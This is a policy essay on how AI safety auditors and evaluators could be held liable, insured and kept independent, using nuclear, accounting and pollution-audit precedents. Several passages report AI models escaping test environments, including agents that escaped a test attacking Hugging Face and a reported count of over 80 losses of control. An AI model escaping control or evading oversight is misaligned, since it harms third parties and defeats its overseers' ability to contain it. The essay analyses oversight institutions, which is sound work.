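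The table shows two hypothetical claims. I assume that each 100 mSv raises the excess relative risk (ERR) by 0.1 in the middle estimate and by 0.5 at the 99th percentile.

| | First worker | Second worker |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Dose | 100 mSv | 300 mSv |
| Middle estimate of ERR | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Probability on the middle estimate | 0.1 / 1.1 = 9% | 0.3 / 1.3 = 23% |
| ERR at the 99th percentile | 0.5 | 1.5 |
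| Probability at the 99th percentile | 0.5 / 1.5 = 33% | 1.5 / 2.5 = 60% |
| Result | No payment | $150,000 and medical care |

The second worker would probably lose an ordinary lawsuit, where a claimant must show that radiation was more likely than not the cause. Congress chose to pay many people whose cancers had other causes so that fewer of those harmed by radiation would go unpaid. If the government cannot reconstruct doses accurately enough, it can add a whole group of workers to a special cohort. Members who develop any of 22 types of cancer are paid without a calculation, so poor record-keeping does not always count against the worker.

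The epidemiologist Sander Greenland argued in 1999 that the formula can understate the true probability, because it leaves out people who would have developed cancer anyway but got it earlier due to their exposure.

Among AI workers, a similar scheme is easiest to imagine for content moderators, once researchers can estimate how much each kind of material raises the risk of psychological illness. A catastrophe caused by AI usually wouldn't require the calculation, because investigators may be able to use computer logs to trace an attack to a particular model. They would then have to determine whether anyone had been careless.

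### Negligence and malpractice

California's negligence rule makes people responsible for injuries caused by their lack of "ordinary care or skill". A jury decides what reasonable care required. It can consider what other companies do, but an entire industry may be careless. In *T.J. Hooper* (1932), an appeals court held tugboat owners liable for sailing without working radios, which would have warned the crews of a storm, even though most tugs did not carry them.

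In malpractice cases against doctors or lawyers, the profession has much more influence. A doctor usually meets the standard by doing what competent doctors would do in the same situation, and other doctors explain to the jury what that is. Where respectable practitioners disagree, a doctor can normally follow any accepted approach. Professional membership can therefore protect someone who makes a defensible decision that turns out badly. It can also mean being held to a higher standard, because courts compare specialists with other specialists.

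American courts have seldom extended this treatment to software developers. In 1979 a federal court in New Jersey rejected a claim of "computer malpractice" in *Chatlos Systems v. National Cash Register*, reasoning that the work's technical complexity and importance to business did not justify a new kind of liability. In 1992 another federal court in New Jersey said that clients place special trust in professionals because of their licences and ethical codes, which computer consultants lacked. One exception is *Diversified Graphics v. Groves* (1989), in which an appeals court accepted a professional standard for an accounting firm that had helped a client choose a computer system. The firm's own guidelines had adopted the accountants' professional standards. Contracts also settle many software disputes, often by limiting what the customer can recover.

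In *Software as a Profession* (2020), Bryan Choi, a law professor at Ohio State University, proposed malpractice rules for software developers, even though they are not licensed. He argues that courts have looked for the wrong things when deciding whether to apply a professional standard. In his account, they need one when a service is essential, mistakes can be severe and experts cannot agree on one correct way to do the work. Even careful programmers write code with errors, so a jury cannot infer carelessness from a failure.

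In *AI Malpractice* (2024), Choi thought strict liability, under which the claimant doesn't have to prove carelessness, was the best starting point for AI because society did not yet depend on it as it does on other software. Later, courts could use ordinary negligence where experts agreed on basic precautions and malpractice rules where the work required judgement. AI use has spread quickly since then, which strengthens the case for moving to negligence and malpractice rules.

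Other legal scholars would rely less on courts to find a professional standard. In *AI's Hippocratic Oath*, Chinmayi Sharma proposes licensing AI engineers and having them develop technical standards, partly to give them more power against their employers. Gabriel Weil wants strict liability for certain AI harms, with punitive damages for risks too large for any developer to pay for afterwards. He worries that negligence liability depends on whether a developer skipped a known precaution, when for some systems no known precaution may be enough.

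I think Choi's division works well for AI safety staff. Checking whether a test environment can reach the internet is a basic precaution, and a jury can understand a failure to do it. Deciding whether an ambiguous test result justifies delaying a model is closer to a doctor's diagnosis. But a malpractice standard requires independent practitioners who can testify about normal practice. Because there are only a few frontier developers, much of the evidence of normal practice might be the defendant's own habits.

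### Who pays for a missed hazard

Suppose an evaluator at an AI developer wrongly reports that a test environment is isolated. An outside audit firm accepts the report, and its lead auditor signs the annual audit. A model then escapes during a test and damages a hospital's computers.

The developer is the obvious defendant because it ran the test, can afford to pay, and, as an employer, is normally liable for mistakes its employees make in their work. The hospital could also sue the evaluator personally, but would have little reason to. California employers must generally cover losses that employees incur in doing their jobs. A safety officer is in much the same position unless they acted dishonestly or broke a law that imposes personal penalties.

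The hospital's right to sue the audit firm is less certain, because the hospital never hired the firm. Accountants have faced this question for almost a century. In the 1920s the firm Touche, Niven certified the accounts of a rubber importer that was in fact insolvent, and supplied 32 copies for the importer to show to banks and others. Ultramares, a lender, relied on one and lost its money. In *Ultramares v. Touche* (1931), New York's highest court refused to let the lender recover for mere carelessness. Judge Benjamin Cardozo feared liability "in an indeterminate amount for an indeterminate time to an indeterminate class". The lender could still sue for fraud, and very serious carelessness could be evidence of fraud.

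Later courts and legislatures drew the line in different places.

| Rule | Where it has applied | Who may sue over a careless audit, besides the client? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Close relationship | New York, as refined in 1985 | Someone who the auditor knew would rely on the report for a particular purpose, and with whom it had some direct link |
| Known group | Many states, including California since 1992 for misleading statements | A member of a limited group that the auditor meant the report to influence |
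| Foreseeable users | New Jersey from 1983 to 1995 | Anyone the auditor could have expected to rely on the report for a proper business purpose |

For AI audits, the second rule seems a reasonable compromise on financial losses. A bank that receives an audit report before lending to a developer could sue if the auditor knew why the bank wanted the report, but a member of the public who read the published summary in Illinois probably could not. The third rule would give auditors the strongest reason to be careful, but one report on a widely used model could bring claims from millions of people.

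These rules mainly concern financial loss, and courts allow claims for physical injury more readily. In 1969 a California appeals court allowed a woman to sue the publisher of *Good Housekeeping* after she slipped in shoes that carried the magazine's seal of approval. A firm that takes on safety work for a client can also owe a duty to strangers if its carelessness increases their danger, or if people rely on its work. The hospital would have a stronger case if a patient had been hurt than if its only loss was the money it paid engineers to restore its files.

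Illinois requires the lead AI auditor to sign the audit report. A signature does not automatically make the auditor liable, but it identifies a person to question and possibly to sue. For audits of public companies, regulators have required American firms since 2017 to disclose the name of the partner in charge, but on a separate form, partly because naming the partner in the report might have exposed that person to more lawsuits.

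The nuclear system suggests a sensible order of liability. The developer would pay first, since it controls the danger and profits from it. The audit firm would pay for its own carelessness, up to an amount it can insure. Individuals would pay only for dishonesty or recklessness, but could lose a credential for lesser failures. Making the lead auditor pay for every mistake would add little money for victims and discourage experienced people from signing audits.

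### How SB 813 lost its legal shield

California's SB 813 began as an attempt to give audited developers legal protection. Under the March 2025 version, private organisations designated by the attorney general would have certified AI models and applications. Certification at the time of an injury would have been a complete defence to claims for personal injury or property damage, except in cases of intentional misconduct.

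*SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025), the California Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis for the bill's first hearing, gave the example of a company that notices serious faults in certified self-driving software but still puts its cars on the road. Under the bill, if one of those cars killed a pedestrian, the family could sue neither the company nor the software's developer. The committee also warned that certifiers competing for clients would be tempted to lower their standards. Fathom, the bill's sponsor, hoped to become a certifier.

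The Consumer Attorneys of California, who represent injured people, argued that the liability shield was unnecessary because a developer could already tell a court that it had followed a good independent standard. They also argued that victims should not lose their rights because a standard was poor. I find this persuasive. The best argument for the shield was that developers needed a reason to volunteer for audits, but the original version would also have protected them after a careless audit.

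The bill's author, Senator Jerry McNerney, agreed to replace the defence with a rebuttable presumption that a certified developer had taken due care. This helped developers much less than it might seem, because claimants could overcome the presumption with evidence to the contrary, which people who sue for negligence must normally produce anyway. Later versions dropped the presumption, as the bill's history on CalMatters shows.

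Under a California law, when someone sues over harm from an AI system, an audit's compliance with a standard identified under that law is "relevant to, but not conclusive of, the action". Failing to comply with such a standard does not by itself create liability. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection proposed this approach in July 2026, and the bill-tracking site GovBuddy reproduces the enacted text.

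The clause refers to whether an audit took place, not to its result. A developer could present a clean audit as evidence of care, and a victim could use a critical one to show that the developer knew about the problem. Companies might then ask auditors for cautious wording or avoid audits. The clause also leaves open how much an audit should count, so a court would probably have to consider what the auditors examined, how competent they were, and whether the model had changed since. An auditor's credential could matter here, since each side would want to defend or attack the auditor.

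### California's suit against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026 California sued OpenAI over the July attack on Hugging Face by agents that had escaped a test. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), the state sued under the Unfair Competition Law, which covers unlawful, unfair and fraudulent business practices, and under public nuisance law, which protects rights that a community shares. It did not claim negligence or malpractice.

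The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* calls the attack "entirely foreseeable", alleging that OpenAI knew its models were dangerous and tested them in a flawed environment without proper oversight. It alleges that OpenAI missed or ignored signs of an escape in the preceding weeks and learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it. The state also alleges that OpenAI broke its own policies and misled the public about its safeguards. According to the complaint, OpenAI acknowledged more than 80 losses of control during testing but had publicly disclosed only 27.

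*California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that OpenAI said the state had singled it out over a problem every major AI laboratory has identified. The company also pointed to its published reports and stronger safeguards. If other laboratories had the same problem, that may help OpenAI argue that it followed normal practice, although the tugboat case shows that this is not always a defence.

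The state wants a court order to change OpenAI's practices, the surrender of related profits, and $2,500 from each of two defendants for every violation. If each of 80 incidents counted as one violation, the penalties would total $400,000. The total could be far higher if the court counted misleading statements to individual users as violations. In 2022 a California appeals court upheld penalties of about $302 million against Johnson & Johnson for misleading marketing of pelvic implants, at $1,250 per violation.

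The allegations also show why written records should matter to safety staff. A signed test approval could help a developer prove that it had checked the environment, while a written warning that managers ignored could help the state's case. Companies have some incentive to put less in writing, which is a good reason to make such records compulsory, as the NRC does for radiation protection.

### What federal bills would change

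Members of Congress have proposed several ways to make it easier to hold AI developers liable. The AI LEAD Act, introduced in the Senate in 2025, would treat AI systems as products. Barnes & Thornburg's *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards for AI Systems* (2025) explains that developers could face claims for defective design, failure to warn, broken promises about a product and strict liability. Companies that use someone else's AI system, called deployers, could be liable for misusing it or changing it without permission. Otherwise, a deployer could ask to leave the case if the developer was available and able to pay. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee, the bill would apply to any lawsuit filed after enactment, even if the harm occurred earlier.

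Some courts have started to treat AI as a product even without a new law. UIC Law Library's *AI as a Product* cites *Garcia v. Character.AI*, in which a court allowed a product liability claim against a chatbot's developer to proceed. The professional status of the developer's staff matters less in such claims, because much of the argument is about the product. Safety staff would still matter as witnesses to what tests had found and which safer designs were possible.

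Other proposals focus on conduct. A discussion draft of the Trump America AI Act would require developers and deployers to prevent foreseeable harm, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability* (2026). In September, senators discussed letting the commerce secretary demand proof that developers were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm, according to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026). Evaluators' reports could then become part of that proof before anyone had been injured.

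The incidents of 2026 also drew attention to people who have no contract with the developer. *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026) describes Representative Lori Trahan's draft CLAIM Act, which would make it easier for these third parties to sue. The SAFE AI Act would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). Several senators would go further and make both users and makers of advanced models criminally liable for misuse, according to Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks*.

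The Future of Life Institute (2026), an advocacy group, has written a model bill that would impose strict liability for catastrophic harm from the most powerful AI systems. The institute argues that victims cannot prove negligence when the evidence is inside the developer's laboratory. Its companion bill would cancel contracts that pass a frontier developer's liability to other businesses. Strict liability would reduce an audit firm's risk, because victims could recover from the developer without proving that anyone had been careless. The developer might still sue the auditor afterwards to recover part of the cost.

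### Whether insurers will cover AI auditors

Auditors normally buy professional indemnity insurance, which pays for claims that their work was careless. In November 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that the insurers AIG, Great American and W. R. Berkley had asked American regulators for permission to exclude AI risks from their policies. Berkley's proposed exclusion applied to claims from any actual or alleged use or development of AI by anyone. An AI auditor with that exclusion in its policy would have little protection for its main business.

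Armilla sells insurance against AI system failures through the Lloyd's market, and AIUC combines insurance for AI agents with its own standard and regular tests. These products mainly protect companies that sell or use AI. An insurer could also cover auditors if they had trained staff, used a second reviewer and recorded which systems they could not examine. It might charge less if the staff were certified, which would create demand for a credential without a new law.

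Catastrophic claims are much harder to insure. Suppose an audit firm earns $5 million a year from frontier developers, and a missed hazard could lead to a $1 billion claim. If the annual chance of such a claim is 1 in 1,000, the expected cost is $1 million a year, and the firm could perhaps afford the premium. If the chance is 1 in 50, the expected cost is $20 million a year, four times the firm's income from this work. No insurer has the claims history to tell which figure is closer. An insurer would therefore probably limit coverage to perhaps $10 million or $50 million. The firm would ask its client to agree to a similar cap on the firm's liability, but that contract cannot limit claims by third parties.

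Congress could require developers to buy liability insurance that also covers their auditors and staff, with a second layer funded jointly by all developers, like the one in the Price-Anderson Act. But five frontier developers would each have to contribute $3 billion to match the $15 billion from reactor operators. The largest might manage it, while a smaller one could go bankrupt because of a competitor's accident. A cap on liability would also raise the familiar objection that it subsidizes the industry, and it would be harder to justify because nobody knows how large the worst AI accident could be.

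Audit firms may have to settle their terms before legislators act. Hashim and colleagues report that the White House's AI task force has given frontier developers until 31 December 2026 to hire external safety auditors. Until an insurer will cover more of the liability, large, well-capitalized accounting firms will find it easier to accept that work than the small specialist laboratories that know most about testing models.

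## Independence from the companies being checked

An external auditor may not be independent, because the client normally chooses the auditor, pays it and can decline to hire it again. The problem is more obvious in radiation protection, where most radiation safety officers are paid by the organisation they oversee.

### What offsets the officer's salary

The officer is only one of several people who can discover a violation. Government inspectors visit hospitals and other licence holders, often without warning. Nuclear power stations also have resident inspectors from the NRC, usually at least two per site, who work at the plant every day. These inspectors are not allowed to own shares in the companies that run reactors, and they normally move to another site within seven years. Licence holders' fees cover most of the NRC's budget, but no operator can choose its inspector or withhold a fee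 because it disliked a report.

Outside laboratories read the workers' badges, so a radiation safety officer cannot easily lower an embarrassing dose on the record. Workers can also check their own doses, because their employer must send them a yearly report if their dose exceeded 1 mSv or if they ask for one. They may talk to an inspector in private and ask the NRC to inspect their workplace.

Since 1978, federal law has protected nuclear staff who report problems. Someone who loses a job after raising a safety concern has 180 days to complain to the Labor Department. The employee must show that the report contributed to the dismissal. The employer must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have dismissed the person anyway. The department can order the employer to reinstate the employee with back pay, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission can separately fine the employer.

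These protections failed at Hunters Point, a former naval shipyard in San Francisco. The Navy hired the engineering company Tetra Tech to clean up radioactive contamination there, and the company's own staff took many of the soil samples used to check the work. Bert Bowers, its radiation safety representative on the site, said the company forced him out in 2011 after he reported lapses. When the Navy noticed odd results in 2012, Tetra Tech investigated itself. The NRC later proposed a fine of $7,000. Two Tetra Tech supervisors eventually pleaded guilty to falsifying records in a scheme to pass off clean soil as samples from suspect areas, and in 2018 a judge sentenced each of them to eight months in prison.

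An accredited laboratory could not have prevented this, because it can only measure the soil it receives. An AI evaluator has the same problem when given the wrong version of a model or only harmless transcripts.

### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

The best evidence on how payment affects auditors comes from the Indian state of Gujarat. From 1996, its most polluting factories had to hire an auditor every year to measure their air and water pollution and report to the state regulator. The auditors needed the regulator's approval, and their teams had to include qualified engineers and scientists. But each factory chose its own auditor and paid the fee.

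Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different system over two years. They took 473 factories around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat and put 233 of them, chosen at random, under new rules. The other 240 carried on as before. The new rules made four changes:

- The researchers assigned an auditor to each factory at random.
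- A central pool paid every auditor the same fee, set high enough to cover the cost of proper measurements.
- Engineers from independent technical colleges went back to a random sample of the factories and repeated the auditors' measurements.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings matched the repeat measurements.

The researchers also arranged repeat measurements at factories under the old system. Auditors had reported that 7% of these factories exceeded the limit for particulates, the soot and dust in chimney smoke, but the repeat measurements showed that 59% did. At least 52 of every 100 factories were therefore over the limit but reported as under it. Many of the false readings were just below the limit, which suggests that auditors invented numbers that would pass without looking too good.

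Under the new rules, auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory complied. The factories' emissions also fell by 0.21 standard deviations on average, mostly because the worst polluters cut back. Those factories risked the most from an honest report, because the regulator reserved its heaviest penalties, such as closure, for extreme violations.

Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time, and they reported more honestly when the factory they were auditing wasn't paying them. They already knew how to measure smoke, so another examination would have changed very little. This seriously weakens the case that a credential would produce honest AI audits.

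The experiment cannot show which of the four changes mattered most, because the researchers introduced the first three together and added the fourth a year later. It also relied on conditions that AI lacks. Gujarat had hundreds of factories and many auditors to assign, and an engineer could return to a chimney and repeat a measurement with the same instrument. Two honest AI evaluators can get different results from the same model, so somebody would have to standardize the test conditions before treating a discrepancy as evidence of dishonesty.

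### American accounting after 2002

American accountants went through a milder reform after the energy company Enron collapsed in 2001. Its auditor, Arthur Andersen, had earned $25 million from auditing Enron in 2000 and another $27 million from consulting and other work. A strict audit could have cost the firm both. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 changed several parts of this relationship:

- A committee of independent directors hires and oversees the auditor, instead of the executives whose figures it checks.
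- The auditor may not sell most kinds of consulting to the same client.
- The lead partner must hand over the client after five years.
- An audit firm may not audit a company whose chief executive or senior finance officers worked on that company's audit in the previous year.
- A new public board inspects the audit firms, paid for by fees on listed companies and brokers.

The client still chooses and pays the auditor. In 2023 the board's inspectors found that 46% of the audits they reviewed lacked enough evidence to support the auditor's opinion. The figure for all audits is probably lower, because the inspectors deliberately select risky ones. But after twenty years of inspections, not all auditors work carefully, even though the profession has examinations, licences and a long history of lawsuits against auditors.

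### What Anthropic lets METR see and publish

An AI evaluator's independence depends on who chooses it, who pays it, what it may see, who can delay or cut its report, and whether it and the company it checks may later hire each other's staff. Arrangements in late 2026 differ most on access and publication.

On 15 October Anthropic announced that it had begun giving a METR team employee-like access. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six people received company equipment, desks and access similar to that of Anthropic's risk assessors. Kanehiro Akinai (2026) describes the exceptions, which include customer data, legally privileged information and the internal design of the models. The six work apart from the rest of METR so that secrets don't reach colleagues who deal with other developers.

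Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes, but it can require METR to remove information in categories agreed beforehand, and it has the final say on what falls into them. METR may tell the public how much access it had. Anthropic's other evaluators are still on more restrictive terms. At the lowest of its three levels, the company decides what to show them and must approve whatever they publish.

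Redaction can remove important evidence from an evaluator's report. Between August and October, METR studied how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research, under terms that let Anthropic redact any non-public information. METR could publish its main conclusions, but its November report, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative. Anthropic's reason was that the details could help other developers move faster.

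*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that most of the METR team thought Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before on clearly specified tasks, though a factor of 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised them. In its public report in August, Anthropic had said its research had sped up by less than a factor of two. In the private version, Anthropic was less certain and called a higher figure plausible. METR acknowledged that readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

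Anthropic's reason is believable, since a rival would like to know exactly how the company speeds up its work. But outsiders can't tell whether a redaction is justified or merely convenient for the company. Anthropic's proposal for federal rules, which the California Assembly's privacy committee quoted in July, would have evaluators comment publicly on whether a developer's redactions were appropriate and important. That would help, although readers would still have to trust the evaluator.

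METR has disagreed with Anthropic in public. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR accepted that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold. According to Akinai, METR wrote in an earlier review, from October, that the risk from misaligned models was low mainly because the models were not capable enough, and gave less credit to safeguards or training. Anthropic could have vetoed that review but did not ask for any redactions.

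Redaction was also less of a problem when several developers took part in the same assessment. In February and March 2026, METR examined the risks from AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The companies gave it access to their most capable internal models and approved the non-public information it released. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) states that, except where noted, no further redacted information was important to its conclusions. The report's subject probably explains part of the difference, because a weakness in one company's monitoring is less useful to competitors than a method for doing research twice as fast.

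### OpenAI's shorter visits

OpenAI followed in November with agreements covering four organisations. Its *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names them as METR, Transluce, Apollo Research and Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models. Each has a separate task and an agreed scope. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working inside OpenAI for four months to find out whether models try to undermine the methods that keep them under control. Transluce has six weeks on site to review OpenAI's internal alignment tests, according to its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

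The assessors publish their own findings, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and request delays. OpenAI had asked for time to fix problems before publication when it set out its principles in September (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*). A short delay is sensible when a report describes a weakness that criminals could exploit. Computer security researchers often give a company 90 days to fix a flaw before they publish it. Without a fixed deadline, though, a developer could keep asking for more time until it had replaced the model and the report no longer mattered.

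Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised "employee level" access in September. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reported that many safety researchers thought the programme fell far short of that. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praised OpenAI for its choice of organisations and for acting voluntarily, but agreed that the pilot did not meet the promise.

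The short visits affect independence as well as access, because an assessor on a six-week contract needs to be invited back, much as the Gujarat auditors needed next year's contract. Apollo did secure the right to explain publicly the conditions and limits it worked under, so readers will at least know what it could not examine.

### The Californian and European rules

California's AB 1405 sets rules of conduct for registered AI auditors. According to CalMatters, an auditor may not seek, negotiate or accept a job with a client while taking part in its audit. The auditor must also refuse the work if it has a financial, business or employment interest that would reasonably be expected to impair its independence. The version of SB 813 that the Assembly's privacy committee analysed in July listed conflicts of interest that impair independence as a factor in deciding whether to suspend or end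 an auditor's registration. Both measures leave the choice of auditor to the client. AB 1405 creates a fund to run the register, not to pay for audits.

An earlier version of AB 1405 would have barred auditors from taking a job with a client for 12 months after an audit, and from auditing anyone who had employed them in the previous 12 months. The legislature dropped both restrictions, so an auditor can now start discussing a job with a developer days after finishing its audit report. The remaining rule against impaired independence might still bar someone who left a developer last month from auditing it, but the auditor would have to judge whether the rule applied.

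The European Union's Digital Services Act has stricter rules for the auditors of very large platforms. An audit firm may not have sold the platform other services related to the audited matters in the 12 months before the audit, and must promise not to sell any in the 12 months after it. It may not audit the same platform for more than ten years in a row or accept a fee that depends on the result. The platform must give the firm the data, access to premises and answers it needs. The platform then publishes the report and may redact confidential information, but it must send regulators the complete version with its reasons for the cuts, so that they can judge whether the redactions were fair.

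In the table, "weak" means that the company under examination largely controls the matter, and "strong" means that it has little control.

| Arrangement | Choice of evaluator | Access | Publication | Conflicts and later jobs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic and METR | Weak: Anthropic chooses | Fairly strong: similar to an employee's, but voluntary | Partial: no veto, but Anthropic decides which material it may redact | Partial: no shares in the company or financial dependence on it |
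| OpenAI's pilot | Weak: OpenAI chooses | Partial: an agreed scope for a limited time | Partial: OpenAI can redact material and request delays | Partial: disclosure of conflicts and cooling-off periods |
| California's AB 1405 | Weak: the client chooses | Weak: the auditor can only report gaps | Weak: the report goes to the client | Partial: no job talks during the audit |
| EU Digital Services Act | Weak: the platform chooses | Strong: the law requires it | Fairly strong: regulators see the full report | Fairly strong: limits on other services, fees and length of service |

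None of them does well in the first column, but who pays varies more. The European law requires platforms to pay for their own audits, and Californian clients will normally pay for theirs too. METR and other nonprofits have discussed using their own money for part of the work at Anthropic. That would protect them from losing a fee but leave them dependent on donors.

### Friends and future employers

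Personal ties and dependence on a company for access can put pressure on its checkers, as money can. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because METR has few staff, Anthropic can end METR's access, and many people in the two organisations know each other. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works in a shared research centre that also hosts some of them. Gyges points out that an accountant who had lived with or dated someone at the client would generally have a conflict of interest.

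Critics are right that METR's authority is limited, since it cannot stop a model's release or require a company to let it stay. It is harder to judge whether social ties affect METR's work. METR has published conclusions that Anthropic would presumably have preferred to avoid, but friendship may still affect which questions an evaluator thinks to ask, and a published report would not show that.

A strict rule on moving between employers would shrink an already small pool of qualified auditors, because the people who best understand how a frontier model can go wrong have often helped to build one. Beth Barnes, who founded METR, used to work at OpenAI. Under the 12-month bar, a researcher who left a developer could not have audited it for a year, and by then much of what they knew about its systems would have been out of date.

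Moving from a developer to an evaluator calls for different rules than moving the other way. Someone who has left a developer brings useful knowledge, and could work on its competitors' models for the first year. An evaluator who hopes to join a developer has a reason to please it in the report. A 12-month wait before joining is more useful in this second case, and the field would lose little expertise if the evaluator could keep evaluating during the wait. The rule would probably need to cover only the people who led an audit or signed the report, much as the American rule for accountants concentrates on senior finance posts.

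### Pooled money, assigned evaluators and government staff

The Gujarat experiment suggests paying evaluators from a pool, and at least one developer agrees. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) acknowledges that there is no settled system for funding independent evaluation. According to Akinai, Anthropic thinks the money should eventually come from a fund with several contributors or from government. The company has set itself a deadline of 15 December to propose how governments could support embedded evaluators.

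For now, Anthropic pays the consulting firm Accenture directly. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation over five years. In December 2025, they also formed a business group to help Accenture's clients adopt Anthropic's models. An American accounting firm could not have such a business relationship with a company it audits. Accenture's work may still find flaws that Anthropic wants to fix, but the public has less reason to rely on that work than on a nonprofit's.

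A pool would be affordable. If 100 evaluators each cost $500,000 a year, including equipment and travel, the total would be $50 million, or $10 million for each of five frontier developers. Anthropic's planned investment alone averages $200 million a year. A levy would need to rise with revenue, since $10 million is 2% of revenue for a developer that only just meets Illinois's $500 million threshold. The European Commission already charges large platforms a supervisory fee of up to 0.05% of their worldwide yearly net income.

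Finding enough people is harder than raising the money. A regulator that assigned evaluators by lottery might have only four or five organisations to choose from, and would have to exclude some for conflicts of interest or lack of expertise. Developers would object that an assigned evaluator could carry secrets from one competitor to the next. They might also share less with an evaluator they had not chosen. Even if a law required companies to hand over documents, it would be hard to make their engineers mention doubts they had never written down.

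A regulator could instead let each developer reject an evaluator for a stated conflict, then choose from those that remain. It could also copy the repeat measurements. If 100 people audit frontier developers, ten more could redo about a tenth of their work, chosen at random after the first team has finished, so that the first team would not know which results would be checked. This would probably do more for honesty than choosing at random among four evaluators, and it needs few additional specialists.

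Anthropic also has a possible remedy inside the company. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose the board, can now demand an outside audit of the company's risk reports. The trust had not yet asked for one. If it also chose the auditor, it would act much like the independent directors who hire accountants.

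Government evaluators are the closest equivalent to the NRC's resident inspectors. They would not need a developer's invitation to return, and they could have a legal right to enter. Federal employees who leak trade secrets commit a crime, which should ease some of the worry about confidentiality. But governments pay less than AI companies, and political leaders can pressure the evaluators.

Inspectors who work permanently inside a company can become too deferential to it. Anthropic compares its arrangement with METR to bank supervision, in which examiners work inside the largest banks. Carmen Segarra, who examined Goldman Sachs for the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, said that the Fed dismissed her in 2012 because she refused to soften a finding about Goldman. The Fed denied this. Her secret recordings, which journalists published in 2014, captured colleagues deferring to Goldman. The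 NRC limits how long an inspector stays at one plant partly to prevent such deference, and embedded AI evaluators could have a similar limit once there are enough of them to rotate.

Secrecy weakens all of these remedies. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argues that talk of "verifying" and "auditing" is premature because there are no settled methods for measuring whether AI systems might escape human control. When experts have to judge without a standard, other experts need to see the evidence to assess the judgement. Cotra works at METR but wrote the essay in a personal capacity, and the argument runs against METR's interest because its access sets it apart from other organisations.

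GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* recommends continuous assessments, detailed public reports at least every three months, and a clear procedure for escalating serious concerns. The escalation procedure deserves more attention than it gets, because an evaluator who finds an immediate danger needs someone to call outside the company, as a nuclear worker can call the NRC. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that a poorly designed system could protect AI companies more than people. A system that produces private reports only the developer can act on would be one example.

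### Staff inside the companies

Most red-teamers and trust-and-safety workers will never have the independence of an outside auditor. Like radiation safety officers, they need protection when they disagree with their employer. That protection now depends on where they work, what they report and who signs their contract.

Since January 2026, California's frontier AI law has protected employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. They may report a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of the law, to the authorities or to a manager who can deal with it. The largest developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it.

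The narrow definition of catastrophic risk requires a foreseeable and material chance that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. A red-teamer employed by the company who finds that a model gives useful help with a biological weapon is probably covered, but a contractor doing the same tests may not be. A moderator who reports that an employer ignores threats against one person would have to rely on general employment law, which in California protects employees who report what they reasonably believe is a violation of a law.

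Other laws fill some of the gaps. The European Union's whistleblower rules, which also cover contractors, have applied to breaches of its AI Act since August 2026. In 2025 US Senator Chuck Grassley introduced a bill that would protect AI workers nationwide, including independent contractors. Securities law can help when a company has misled its investors, though it is an indirect way to report a danger to users. Frances Haugen, who had worked on election safety and misinformation at Facebook, used it in 2021 when she took internal research to the Securities and Exchange Commission.

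Employers have sometimes used contracts to keep people quiet. Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing staff to promise not to criticise the company, and those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. It abandoned the practice after journalists reported it. Even without such a clause, owning shares gives safety staff a reason not to delay a profitable model, because the delay may reduce their own wealth. A developer could pay its safety staff more in cash and less in shares, and should not tie their bonuses to release dates.

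Outsourced moderators have even less job security. Daniel Motaung, who moderated Facebook content in Kenya for the contractor Sama, said the company dismissed him in 2019 for organising his colleagues. When a platform can cancel a contractor's whole contract, the contractor's supervisors may discourage complaints even if nobody at the platform asks them to.

A professional body can also help. In 1972 San Francisco's new rapid transit system dismissed three engineers who had warned that its automatic train controls were unsafe. Seven months later a faulty component made a train speed up when it should have slowed, and the train ran off the end of the track. The engineers sued, and in 1975 the IEEE told the court that engineers have a professional duty to protect the public and that an employer should not be able to dismiss them for carrying it out. The case settled for $75,000, which was little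 compensation for three careers. A body that certified evaluators could put the same duty in its code of ethics and use part of its fees to pay lawyers when a member loses a job for following it.
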